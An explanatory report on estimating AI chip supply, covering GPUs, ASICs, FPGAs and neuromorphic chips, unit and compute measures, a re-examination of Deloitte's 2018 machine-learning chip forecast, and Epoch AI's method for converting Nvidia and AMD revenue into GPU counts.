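# Forecasting AI hardware supply from chip volumes: GPUs, ASICs, FPGAs and neuromorphic chips

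## The four kinds of AI chip and what a supply forecast counts

A supply forecast for AI hardware is an estimate of how much computing power chipmakers will add for machine learning over a future period, usually a quarter or a year. Most of that power comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built or sold mainly to run the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. The number of these chips and how fast it grows limit how much research AI developers can do and how large a model they can train and serve. For that reason, Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of AI chip sales.

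A forecaster first counts the chips of each kind, mostly from company accounts and analysts' reports, because few makers publish unit sales. One chip may be many times as fast as another, so the forecaster converts the counts to a common unit of computing power before adding them up. The forecaster can then project the total from factory capacity or from the orders that analysts expect, and compare older projections with what makers shipped. Finally, the forecaster estimates how much of the total reaches AI developers, since somebody still has to install the chips, power them and share them out among many users.

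The main subject here is data-centre chips. Phones and sensors contain far more chips that can run a neural network, each with far less computing power. Deloitte's 2017 forecast, *Hitting the accelerator*, said that a GPU for machine learning often drew more than 250 watts, while a chip for a sensor network would have to stay below 10 milliwatts. It put the number of mobile chips running machine learning in 2018 at over half a billion, so a unit count that combined data-centre chips with phone and sensor chips would consist almost entirely of phone chips.

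### How each kind does the arithmetic

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for every item, and none of them depends on the result of another. Training sets the weights by running examples through the network, and inference runs the trained network on new inputs.

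A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in a laptop, does such work largely in sequence. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that AI chips instead run many calculations at once, use low-precision numbers that need fewer transistors, and get data from memory faster. Faster memory access matters because, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), arithmetic speed alone is rarely the limit, and moving numbers often takes more time and energy than multiplying them. Much of the difference between the four kinds of chip lies in how they handle this movement of data.

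A graphics processing unit (GPU) keeps a very large number of small tasks in progress, so that some can compute while others wait for data. Recent GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix. The design comes from computer graphics. The GeForce 256, the first chip to be called a GPU according to *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (2026), processed at least 10 million polygons a second. In 2009 researchers found that the same parallel hardware suited neural networks, and Deloitte puts the gain over CPUs alone at 10 to 100 times, depending on the task. Because GPUs are programmable, a new type of network usually needs only new software, not a new chip. Nvidia and AMD design most of the GPUs in AI data centres and sell them on the open market, subject to US export controls on China. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer,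 makes the processors.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) gives up some of that flexibility for efficiency. In this field the term means a chip designed for machine learning, though it can cover a chip for any single purpose. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the best-known example. At its centre is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours in step, so that the chip fetches a number from memory once and uses it many times. Software plans these data movements in advance. Xu and colleagues note that with this approach, inputs of varying length force the chip to do wasted work, and speed drops sharply if a model's working data slightly exceeds the on-chip memory.

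According to Epoch AI, Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with outside partners. In China, Huawei and Cambricon design their own AI chips. Who can buy a custom chip varies. For years, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and outsiders such as the AI developer Anthropic used them through Google's cloud. Epoch AI expected direct sales to Anthropic to start in 2026. Forecasters can use prices and revenue to count chips on open sale, but chips that a company orders for its own use may show up only in a supplier's accounts.

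A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its owner can rewire after manufacture. Kidd, Lee and Schneier (2025), in *Securing a Silicon Pathway*, explain that the owner does this by loading code, called gateware, which sets the connections between the chip's logic elements. For a neural network, an engineer typically builds a pipeline in which data stream from one stage to the next without passing through external memory, and uses the narrowest number format that keeps the model's results acceptable. The drawbacks of this flexibility are small on-chip memory and wiring congestion, which Xu and colleagues report often leaves only 70 to 80 per cent of the logic usable. FPGAs are usually used for inference, and few people train large networks on them.

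Altera and AMD, which owns the FPGA firm Xilinx, are leading designers of FPGAs, and TSMC and GlobalFoundries are among the manufacturers. Anyone can buy the chips, and customers include Ford and Microsoft. Because FPGAs also go into missiles, cars and mobile networks, forecasters need to estimate the share used for AI. Without that estimate, total FPGA sales are of little use for forecasting AI hardware supply.

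Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons. In a typical design, each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses, called spikes, and sends out its own spike when the sum passes a threshold. The chip does little work when there are no spikes, so it can run on very little power. Its memory sits next to the neurons instead of in a separate block. (Neural networks, which imitate neurons more loosely, are software and run on any of the other chips.) Xu and colleagues find the energy savings most reliable in always-on sensing, where events are naturally rare. The chips are a poor fit for large language models because the savings shrink as spikes become frequent, and holding a billion-weight model entirely in fast on-chip memory would cost too much. Deloitte gave IBM's TrueNorth as its example of these chips, and in 2017 it saw no commercial-scale use of them in data centres.

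### Why a task moves from FPGAs to ASICs

In the history of chips, Deloitte observed, a task has commonly started on general-purpose processors, moved to FPGAs and then moved again to ASICs. The cause lies in how the costs fall. Someone who buys an FPGA pays nothing to design the silicon, because the FPGA maker has spread that cost over all its customers, but pays for the flexibility in every unit. An ASIC can cost tens of millions of dollars before the first chip exists, and each copy is then cheaper. The ASIC becomes the better buy above a certain volume:

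break-even volume = design cost ÷ (FPGA unit cost − ASIC unit cost)

If an FPGA costs $2,000 and an equally capable ASIC costs $500, both assumed prices, the ASIC saves $1,500 per chip. With a design cost of $30 million, which is within Deloitte's range, the ASIC breaks even at $30 million ÷ $1,500, or 20,000 chips. A company that needs 5,000 chips would spend $10 million on FPGAs or $32.5 million on ASICs, including the design cost. At 100,000 chips, the FPGAs would cost $200 million and the ASICs $80 million. A design cost of $300 million would raise the break-even to 200,000 chips. If the design cost stayed at $30 million but each ASIC did the work of two FPGAs, the break-even would fall to about 8,600 ASICs.

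Practice seems to roughly follow the formula. Kidd and colleagues describe FPGAs as chips for research and early versions of a product, and say ASICs or CPUs can replace them as production grows. Jon Peddie Research's *FPGA AI Chip Market to Surpass $100M Shipments by 2031* (2026) likewise places them among test chips and low-volume devices. A forecaster who extends a rising curve of FPGA sales therefore risks overestimating future sales, because a buyer whose task grows enough has a reason to stop buying FPGAs altogether.

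Some factors work against a move to ASICs, even at high volume. Microsoft has put FPGAs in most of its Azure data centres, a scale at which unit cost alone would probably favour an ASIC, but the formula leaves out the value of being able to rewire chips that are already installed. Neural networks also change quickly. If an ASIC cannot run next year's models, the company has to pay for a redesign and reach the break-even volume again with each generation. Nvidia spreads its GPU design costs over millions of chips and many buyers, so most machine learning in data centres moved from CPUs to GPUs without an FPGA stage, and the custom ASIC's main rival today is a GPU.

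### From wafer to server

Large data-centre chips are all made in much the same way. A foundry, usually TSMC, builds the circuits on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. AI dies are big, so one wafer gives only dozens of usable ones. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 per cent of dies pass testing on the most advanced processes. This share, called the yield, falls as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

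Next comes advanced packaging. In its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) process, TSMC mounts one or more good dies on a shared base beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, that sit close to the processor to supply it with data quickly. An Nvidia H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and the newer B300 carries 288. When packaging fails, the die and the memory attached to it can both be scrapped. The finished package is what people normally mean by "a GPU" or "a TPU". Nvidia, or an assembler such as Dell or Supermicro, then builds packages into servers, often eight to a server, or into rack-sized systems with 72.

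*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) models wafers, packaging and HBM separately because the capacity of any one of them can limit the overall supply. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it ships. Most chips sold between April and June therefore contain dies from wafers finished between January and March, so factory figures for one quarter correspond best to sales in the next.

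### Units, money, watts and compute

The same hardware gives very different totals depending on whether one counts racks, GPU packages or processor dies. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 is one rack that holds 72 GPU packages. Each package of this generation, called Blackwell, contains two GPU dies, so the rack holds 144 dies. These counts are easy to confuse. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in late 2025 of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped, he was counting dies, as Epoch AI points out, and the number of packages was three million. Unit volume normally means packages, but a figure may cover packages made, shipped or sold, and these totals can differ by months of inventory.

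Supply can also be measured in money. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimates the rack at about $3.2 million to $3.5 million. Revenue is often the most reliable figure available because listed companies have to report it, but it can mix chips with servers and software. Converting it into units requires an average selling price (revenue from a product divided by units sold), which makers seldom disclose. Power is another measure. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated maximum draw in watts, and warns that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much once servers, networks and the building are included.

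Operations per second come closest to what an AI developer needs to know, but the totals are too large to picture. Forecasters therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so:

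1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 = 2.3 million H100e

Dean converts chips to H100e using a measure that also accounts for the bit width of the numbers, and the choice of number format is one of several reasons to treat H100e as an approximation. On his figures, a Blackwell B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 72-GPU rack is worth about 180 H100e. He counts only chips with at least about a quarter of the H100's rated performance, which excludes phone and sensor chips without anyone sorting them by hand.

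Any such figure also needs a period or a date. Flow is what makers add during a period, and stock is everything in existence on a given date. Dean estimates in his table that makers produced 2 million H100e in 2023 and 5 million in 2024, while the world's stock rose from 4 million at the end of 2023 to 8.5 million a year later. Flow grew 2.5-fold and stock a little more than twofold, so "AI compute doubled" is ambiguous unless we know which one is meant. The estimates also imply that more than half of the stock at the end of 2024 was less than a year old. When growth is this fast, retired chips make little difference to the total, and Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract them.

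In January 2026, Epoch AI's database showed a stock of more than 15 million H100e across chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI aims to count chips from the time of delivery, but data centres may not switch some of them on for weeks or longer.

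## Deloitte's forecast of machine-learning chips for 2018

In December 2017 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte forecast how many chips the world's data centres would buy for machine learning in 2018. The forecast is only a few pages long, but it covers all four kinds of chip and includes enough of Deloitte's working for an outsider to reproduce some of the calculations.

| Kind of chip | Forecast sales in 2018 | Main evidence |
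|---|---|---|
| GPU | over 500,000 | Nvidia's 2016 revenue and its new models |
| FPGA | over 200,000 | Microsoft's statement on FPGAs already in use |
| ASIC | over 100,000 | an outside estimate for Google's TPU |
| Neuromorphic | below 100,000, possibly below 10,000 | no commercial-scale use in data centres |

The figures for GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs are minimums, and they add up to 800,000 chips. Deloitte left neuromorphic chips out of that sum. It estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs were sold in 2016 and said that almost all neural-network work had run on GPUs and CPUs. Sales would therefore at least quadruple in two years.

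### Turning Nvidia's revenue into a number of GPUs

Deloitte explained its GPU estimate for 2016 in an endnote. Nvidia, the main supplier, published its data-centre revenue but not how many GPUs that revenue came from. Nvidia's fiscal year 2017 ended in January 2017, so it almost matched the calendar year 2016. Deloitte reduced the reported $830 million to about $800 million to fit the calendar year.

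Some of that money did not come from machine learning. Until late 2015, Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $75 million a quarter, mostly for scientific supercomputers. Deloitte assumed that supercomputers and other uses still brought in about $300 million a year, which left $500 million for machine learning.

The last step needed a price. Nvidia sold its GPUs on boards, with memory and cooling included, and it disclosed neither its volume discounts nor its product mix (how much each model contributed to sales). Deloitte relied largely on resale prices and settled on an average of $2,500 to $5,000 a board:

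$500 million ÷ $5,000 = 100,000 boards

$500 million ÷ $2,500 = 200,000 boards

Each board has one GPU, so the number of GPUs equals the number of boards. The top of the range is twice the bottom only because the price is uncertain. The deduction for supercomputers matters less. If those sales had been $400 million, the range would be 80,000 to 160,000. Resale prices are a weak guide and could be too high or too low. A cloud company that orders thousands of boards may pay less per board than a reseller charges, while a used board may sell for less than Nvidia charged for it new.

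Deloitte gave no such calculation for 2018. It pointed to new GPUs that Nvidia had designed for machine learning, whereas earlier data-centre models had been essentially gaming chips. It expected the new GPUs to sell in the hundreds of thousands a year. Sales would have to grow to between 2.5 and 5 times their 2016 level to reach half a million.

### One company's FPGAs and one estimate for the TPU

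Deloitte based its FPGA forecast on Microsoft, which had disclosed that it was already using "hundreds of thousands" of the chips by the summer of 2017. Deloitte could not divide market revenue by a price, because most of the millions of FPGAs sold in 2016, for over $4 billion in total, went to uses other than machine learning. Amazon and Baidu reportedly used FPGAs for machine learning, but in unknown numbers. Deloitte set its minimum for 2018 at 200,000 chips and thought the true figure would almost certainly be higher.

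Microsoft's number was the total it had installed, but Deloitte used it to support a forecast of sales in a single year. A company that has installed 300,000 chips over three years has bought an average of 100,000 a year, and it may buy none in the fourth. According to CIO's *Microsoft Azure networking is speeding up, thanks to custom hardware*, Microsoft had already announced in 2016 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of FPGAs across 15 countries, the same words it used a year later. Many of the chips in use in 2017 must therefore have been in place since 2016, and they are weak evidence of how many Microsoft would buy in 2018.

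Microsoft had bought most of its FPGAs to handle network traffic, not to run neural networks. Deloitte's source for the number was press coverage of Project Brainwave, which Burger (2017), in *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI*, presented as a platform for running neural networks with very short delays. But Firestone, Putnam and colleagues (2018), in *Azure Accelerated Networking*, explain that Microsoft had put an FPGA in every new Azure cloud server since late 2015 to handle network traffic, which would otherwise have taken up CPU cores that Microsoft could rent to customers. The same hardware also ranked Bing search results, compressed data and ran Brainwave.

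An FPGA that mostly moves network traffic but could run a neural network on request might count as one machine-learning chip, a fraction of one, or none. Deloitte did not say how it treated such chips, and the choice also affects its growth figure. If every Azure FPGA counts in 2018, the ones Microsoft bought in 2016 should count too. If there were 200,000 of those, the 2016 total would be 300,000 to 400,000 chips, and a rise to 800,000 would be growth of 2 to 2.7 times, well short of a quadrupling.

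Deloitte had even less evidence for its ASIC figure. Google had not disclosed how many TPUs it had made, so Deloitte cited an estimate of around 100,000 from an August 2017 Forbes article, without saying what period this covered. Intel and Fujitsu also planned to release machine-learning ASICs by 2018. Deloitte said ASIC volumes were hard to predict and could be in the tens or hundreds of thousands. If that range was meant to cover all ASICs, and not only those from new entrants, it starts below Deloitte's own minimum.

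### A quarter, a third or three-eighths

Deloitte's headline was about shares. By the end of 2018, it predicted, FPGAs and ASICs would make up over 25 per cent of the chips that accelerate machine learning in data centres. Its minimum volumes give a much higher share:

(200,000 + 100,000) ÷ 800,000 = 37.5 per cent

"Over 25 per cent" is an accurate but odd way to describe 37.5 per cent. Deloitte's UK press release, published by Cambridge Network (2018), gives the narrower range of a quarter to a third, which excludes 37.5 per cent. One way to reconcile the figures is to hold FPGAs and ASICs at their combined minimum of 300,000 and calculate how many GPUs each share would require.

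| Share of FPGAs and ASICs | GPUs implied | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| 33.3% | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| 30% | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 1,200,000 |

Deloitte may privately have expected 600,000 to 900,000 GPUs and published half a million as a safe minimum. The foreword to Deloitte's *Technology, Media and Telecommunications Predictions 2018* (2018), the collection containing the forecast, supports this reading. It gives the number of machine-learning chips that data centres would install in 2018 as "nearly a million", which implies just under 700,000 GPUs and a share slightly above 30 per cent for other chips.

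The UK release is inconsistent with Deloitte's minimum of 300,000 FPGAs and ASICs. It gives their share as a quarter to a third of a total of 800,000 chips, but a third of 800,000 is only about 267,000. Whoever wrote the release seems to have treated the sum of the minimums as the expected total and taken the share from somewhere else.

Even without that slip, minimum volumes don't determine a minimum share, because Deloitte set no upper limit on FPGAs or GPUs. Extra FPGAs would raise the share and extra GPUs would lower it. The headline's "all chips used" by the end of 2018 is also ambiguous. It could mean every chip then in service, including GPUs from earlier years, whereas the volumes are sales in a single year.

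### What happened in 2018

Nvidia's accounts allow a fairly direct check on the GPU forecast. According to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results*, data-centre revenue was $2,932 million in the year to 27 January 2019, up from $1,932 million the year before. Deloitte's method, with the same deduction and the same prices, gives:

($2,932 million − $300 million) ÷ $5,000 = 526,000 GPUs

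($2,932 million − $300 million) ÷ $2,500 = 1,053,000 GPUs

The whole range lies above half a million, so Deloitte's forecast was right by its own method. The forecast was also cautious. The same calculation gives 326,000 to 653,000 GPUs for the previous fiscal year, so Nvidia may have passed half a million before 2018 began.

The assumptions were out of date by then, though. In 2016 Nvidia's machine-learning customers were buying boards such as the P4 and P40. By fiscal 2019 the growth came largely from a newer generation called Volta, including the V100 GPU and complete DGX computers. The price of a DGX-2 covers 16 GPUs and the rest of the machine, so dividing that revenue by the price of a board overestimates the number of GPUs. The T4, a low-power GPU that Nvidia launched during the year, may have had the opposite effect by lowering the average price.

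The deduction of $300 million also looks too small. Nvidia's *2019 Annual Review* (2019) reports that one American supercomputer, Summit, uses more than 27,000 V100s. At $5,000 each, those GPUs would come to $135 million, almost half the deduction, although Nvidia may have delivered some of them earlier. If supercomputers and other uses had kept the share of revenue that Deloitte gave them for 2016, the deduction for fiscal 2019 would be about $1,100 million. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two choices. The price of $7,500 is an assumption that allows for more expensive products.

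| Average revenue per GPU | GPUs for machine learning, $300 million deducted | GPUs for machine learning, $1,100 million deducted |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1,053,000 | 733,000 |
| $5,000 | 526,000 | 366,000 |
| $7,500 | 351,000 | 244,000 |

The forecast holds if Nvidia earned less than about $5,260 per GPU under the smaller deduction, or less than about $3,660 under the larger one. Nvidia's accounts do not show which deduction is more accurate, so the GPU forecast was plausible but remains unconfirmed.

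Microsoft alone could well have bought 200,000 FPGAs in 2018, which would make Deloitte's minimum about right for FPGAs that *could* run neural networks. Firestone and colleagues put Azure's fleet at more than a million servers in April 2018 and the usual life of a server at three to five years. Keeping a million servers in service at that rate takes 200,000 to 333,000 new ones a year, and each new server came with an FPGA. This estimate is rough because much of the fleet was probably too young to need replacing, while growth would have required extra servers. The size of the fleet also does not show how many of the FPGAs actually ran neural networks.

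Google has since confirmed the scale of the old ASIC estimate of around 100,000 chips, though not its date. In 2016, a Google executive said that the company had deployed "thousands" of TPUs over the past year, according to ChannelNews' *Google Makes Own AI Chips*. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quotes a Google engineer who recalled that his team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 first-generation TPUs and ended up building more than 100,000. The outside estimate was a good one, given that Google's own team was wrong by a factor of ten.

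However, that total covers the whole production run of the first-generation TPU, which Google began using in 2015. By early 2018 Google was renting out access to its TPUs through its cloud and had a second-generation chip, which it linked in groups of 256 called pods. If Google made 100,000 of these newer chips in 2018, they would have filled about 390 pods. It may have made that many, but the first-generation total isn't evidence either way.

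The neuromorphic forecast was a loose upper limit. The chips had no commercial-scale use in data centres, so sales could hardly have come near 100,000. A few hundred research chips would also have met the stricter upper limit of 10,000. Without sales figures from the makers, nobody can say how far sales fell below the forecast.

The headline can't be scored either, because the result depends more on which of Microsoft's FPGAs one counts than on how many chips the makers sold. If combined sales of FPGAs and ASICs had been exactly 300,000, their share would have been between 22 and 36 per cent, given the GPU range from Deloitte's method. But if only 50,000 of the FPGAs ran neural networks, the share with 100,000 ASICs and 526,000 GPUs would be 22 per cent, and the headline would be wrong even at the low end of the GPU range.

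### Units or dollars

Deloitte wrote that it would predict "merely" the number of chips because the dollar value of each kind is different. Counting units is also practical because some chips had no public price. Google built TPUs for its own data centres, so they had no selling price. Microsoft bought its FPGAs, but Firestone and colleagues explain that they could not disclose what it paid.

Estimates of the market's value also varied widely. Deloitte cited one analyst who expected sales of $4.5 billion to $9.1 billion in 2022, and Nvidia's figure of $26 billion for 2020. Nvidia was describing the total available market, meaning everything suppliers could potentially sell, which partly explains the gap. Deloitte took the $26 billion to mean many millions of chips a year, though probably not tens of millions. At the board prices Deloitte gave, $26 billion would buy 5.2 million to 10.4 million.

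For GPUs, though, a revenue forecast would have been easier to check, because Nvidia reported its revenue while Deloitte had to guess the number of units. Half a million GPUs at $2,500 to $5,000 each would have brought in $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, which anyone could have compared with Nvidia's accounts soon after the year ended. After Deloitte's deduction of $300 million, the actual figure was about $2.6 billion, just above the top of the range. There is still no firm figure to check the unit forecast against. Deloitte could have forecast revenue for the chips on open sale and units for the rest.

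A bare count also treats very different chips as equal. Deloitte put a TPU's power draw at about 75 watts, less than a third of what a machine-learning GPU often used, and reported that Nvidia's Volta design was said to be 12 times as good at training as the one before it. If that claim held in practice, half a million Volta GPUs would do the training work of six million older ones, so the growth in units could greatly understate the growth in computing power. (A later section converts the 2018 mix to compute.)

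Some readers mistook Deloitte's share of chips for a share of workloads. AIwire's *FPGAs, ASICs Seen Driving Machine Learning*, for example, reported that FPGAs and ASICs would accelerate more than 25 per cent of machine-learning workloads. For the forecast to support that figure, an average FPGA or ASIC would have to do as much machine-learning work as an average GPU. An FPGA that spends most of its time on network traffic probably does not.

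## Estimating how many GPUs have been sold

Deloitte counted Nvidia's GPUs for 2016 by dividing revenue by a guessed price per board. Forecasters still work this way, because neither Nvidia nor AMD regularly publishes unit sales, but Nvidia's accounts are now more detailed and the division can be done for one model at a time:

units of a model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of revenue ÷ average selling price

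Epoch AI has applied this method to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2022 onwards, leaving out gaming cards and chips for cars. The result is an estimate of packages sold rather than made, so Epoch AI adjusts for changes in inventory in its separate work on factory supply. This adjustment can matter. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, though these figures include parts as well as finished products.

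### One quarter of B300s

NVIDIA (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. Part of this came from networking, meaning the cables and switches that connect GPUs to each other. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives the split as $43.03 billion for compute and $8.19 billion for networking. Dividing the whole $51.2 billion by GPU prices would therefore overstate the number of GPUs sold by 19 per cent.

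Compute revenue also includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 per cent of compute revenue.

The next step is to divide the revenue among GPU models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often give partial figures when they present results. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the next quarter. By October the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI fills the gaps by judgement and merges models that Nvidia does not separate, such as the H100 and H200. For the B300 in this quarter, 65 per cent of hardware revenue is a reasonable share, slightly under two-thirds to leave a few per cent for the older Hopper generation.

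Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at $38,000 to $49,000. With a price near the middle of that range:

$43.03 billion × 0.97 × 0.65 ÷ $43,000 = 631,000 B300s

The two ends of the price range give estimates of 554,000 and 714,000 GPUs sold. Raising the hardware share from 95 to 99 per cent changes the estimate by only about 4 per cent, so most of the effort in this method goes into estimating prices.

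Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its days, as *AI Chip Sales* explains. The fiscal quarter that ended on 26 October 2025 had 91 days, 26 of them in October. Epoch AI's *ai chip production*, a table of units by model generated in January 2026, lists 180,000 B300s for those 26 days, which implies about 630,000 for the fiscal quarter. The other 450,000 are counted in July to September, along with 91,000 from the first 27 days of July, which belong to the previous fiscal quarter. The even spread is only an approximation. B300 sales roughly doubled between the two fiscal quarters, so Nvidia probably shipped more of the 630,000 towards the end of the quarter than at the start. The table's Nvidia rows for the fourth quarter of 2025 stop on 26 October, so reading them as a full quarter would wrongly suggest that sales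 had fallen by 70 per cent.

### The price of a GPU inside a server

The price in the formula is Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, which can be more than the price of a bare GPU and less than a buyer pays for a server. SemiAnalysis estimates the price of a rack of 72 packages at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per package. Some of that is for networking, which Nvidia books separately. If a company such as Dell assembles the rack, Nvidia receives nothing for the ordinary server parts. Epoch AI treats 18 per cent as a rough upper bound on the networking share, and subtracting that leaves $36,000 to $40,000. It settled on $35,000 to $40,000 for a B200 in such a rack, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it admits is somewhat unprincipled.

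Other evidence suggests lower prices. The bank HSBC put the rack at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU before any deduction. Epoch AI puts the B200's bill of materials at about $6,400, which would imply a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on the B200.

Revenue from server parts other than GPUs affects the estimate less for Hopper. An eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38 per cent more than its GPUs, but a 2023 estimate put complete servers at only 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. On those figures, the other parts account for about 5.5 per cent of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses a price range wide enough to cover them rather than deducting them separately.

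Summed by year, the January 2026 table gives these totals for Nvidia, in thousands of packages:

| Period | A100 | H100 and H200 | Versions for China | Blackwell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 31 January | 702 | 39 | 28 | 0 | 769 |
| 2023 | 193 | 889 | 209 | 0 | 1,292 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2,672 | 963 | 201 | 3,836 |
| 2025, to 26 October | 0 | 707 | 533 | 2,337 | 3,577 |

The A800, H800 and H20 are versions for China that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, total unit sales fell from 1.07 million to 1.03 million, while Nvidia's compute revenue grew by about half as customers bought much faster and more expensive GPUs.

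### Four million Hoppers for $100 billion

Outsiders have had one good chance to check these estimates against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, excluding China. That is $25,000 each on average, in line with many press reports of H100 prices.

Epoch AI's revenue split gives a different sum. Multiplying each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share produces about $126 billion, and the count then depends on the price:

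$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million GPUs

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million GPUs

Huang is unlikely to have described 5 million GPUs as 4 million, so Epoch AI favours an average price closer to $30,000. Its final model, in which prices vary by year, gives 4.3 million GPUs.

Several factors could help explain the extra $26 billion. Server parts, at 5.5 per cent, would account for about $7 billion, though Huang's total arguably should have included them. The Hopper total also includes sales of the L40, a lower-grade GPU that Epoch AI rounds down to zero, but one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of these sales for 2023. Epoch AI may also have attributed too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell. Rounding probably explains much of the rest. If the true figures were 3.8 million GPUs and $110 billion, the average price would be about $29,000, and a speaker might well round the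 figures to 4 million and $100 billion.

Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's count, so the agreement between 4.3 million and 4 million is not an independent test of the method. The Blackwell figures are a better test.

### Six million dies or three million packages

Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, which also excluded China, counted the two dies in each package separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. Only the small print on his slide indicated this. A Hopper package has a single GPU die, so the Hopper figure of 4 million needs no conversion. Nvidia had therefore shipped 25 per cent fewer Blackwell packages than Hopper packages, although comparing the two original figures directly would suggest 50 per cent more. Product names can also cause confusion, because a GB200 "superchip" combines two packages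 with a CPU. If Nvidia had sold all 3 million packages in that form, they would make 1.5 million superchips, or about 42,000 racks of 72 packages each.

Analysts can catch the mistake by checking the count against revenue. Epoch AI's counts and mid-range prices imply Blackwell sales of about $100 billion by October 2025. If those sales covered 6 million packages, each would have sold for less than $17,000, well below the price of an H100.

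Even after the conversion, Epoch AI's figure is too low. It estimates 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s, or 2.54 million packages, against Nvidia's 3 million. Rounding can't explain the 15 per cent gap, since 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. The gap also exceeds Epoch AI's stated uncertainty, since the upper ends of its 90% intervals for every Blackwell model in every quarter add up to only 2.97 million. Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in any others, but these intervals look too narrow.

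One possible explanation for the gap is a lower average price. For the same $100 billion to cover 3 million packages, the average price would have to be about $33,300 instead of $39,400. That is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and well below its range for the B300, so price could explain the whole gap only if both ranges were wrong. Cheaper variants would also lower the average. Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs outside the large racks, and Epoch AI counts the less powerful B100 as a B200.

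The gap could also come from how revenue is divided between generations. Epoch AI counts 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang did, worth roughly $9 billion. If that revenue came from Blackwell instead, it would add about 220,000 packages, a little less than half of the shortfall. A lower average price could account for the rest. With $109 billion of Blackwell revenue, 3 million packages would need an average price of about $36,000, which is only 8 per cent below Epoch AI's and within its ranges.

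The pace of deliveries also suggests that Epoch AI's count is too low. Nvidia said that by April 2025 its largest cloud customers were installing almost 1,000 racks a week. Thirteen weeks at that rate would require 936,000 packages, but Epoch AI counts only 651,000 Blackwells for April to June. The rate may not have held for the whole quarter, and installation can trail sales by weeks. Still, the most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's Blackwell price estimates are somewhat too high and that it attributed a little too much revenue to Hopper. Epoch AI did not resolve the difference.

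### AMD's GPUs

AMD makes the count harder by reporting its Instinct GPUs in the same data-centre segment as its EPYC server processors, so forecasters have to estimate GPU revenue before they can convert it into a number of chips. They rely mainly on AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD also said that quarterly revenue from its MI300 GPUs first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters to fit these two figures, with the GPU share of the segment rising from about 30 per cent at the start of 2024 to 47 per cent at the end.

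$5 billion would buy 333,000 to 500,000 GPUs at the price of an MI300X, the main model that year, which was $10,000 to $15,000. Epoch AI refines this estimate by running the calculation many times with prices, revenue and product mix drawn at random from their ranges. Its median estimates add up to about 480,000 GPUs for 2024, an eighth of Nvidia's total, and 313,000 for the first nine months of 2025.

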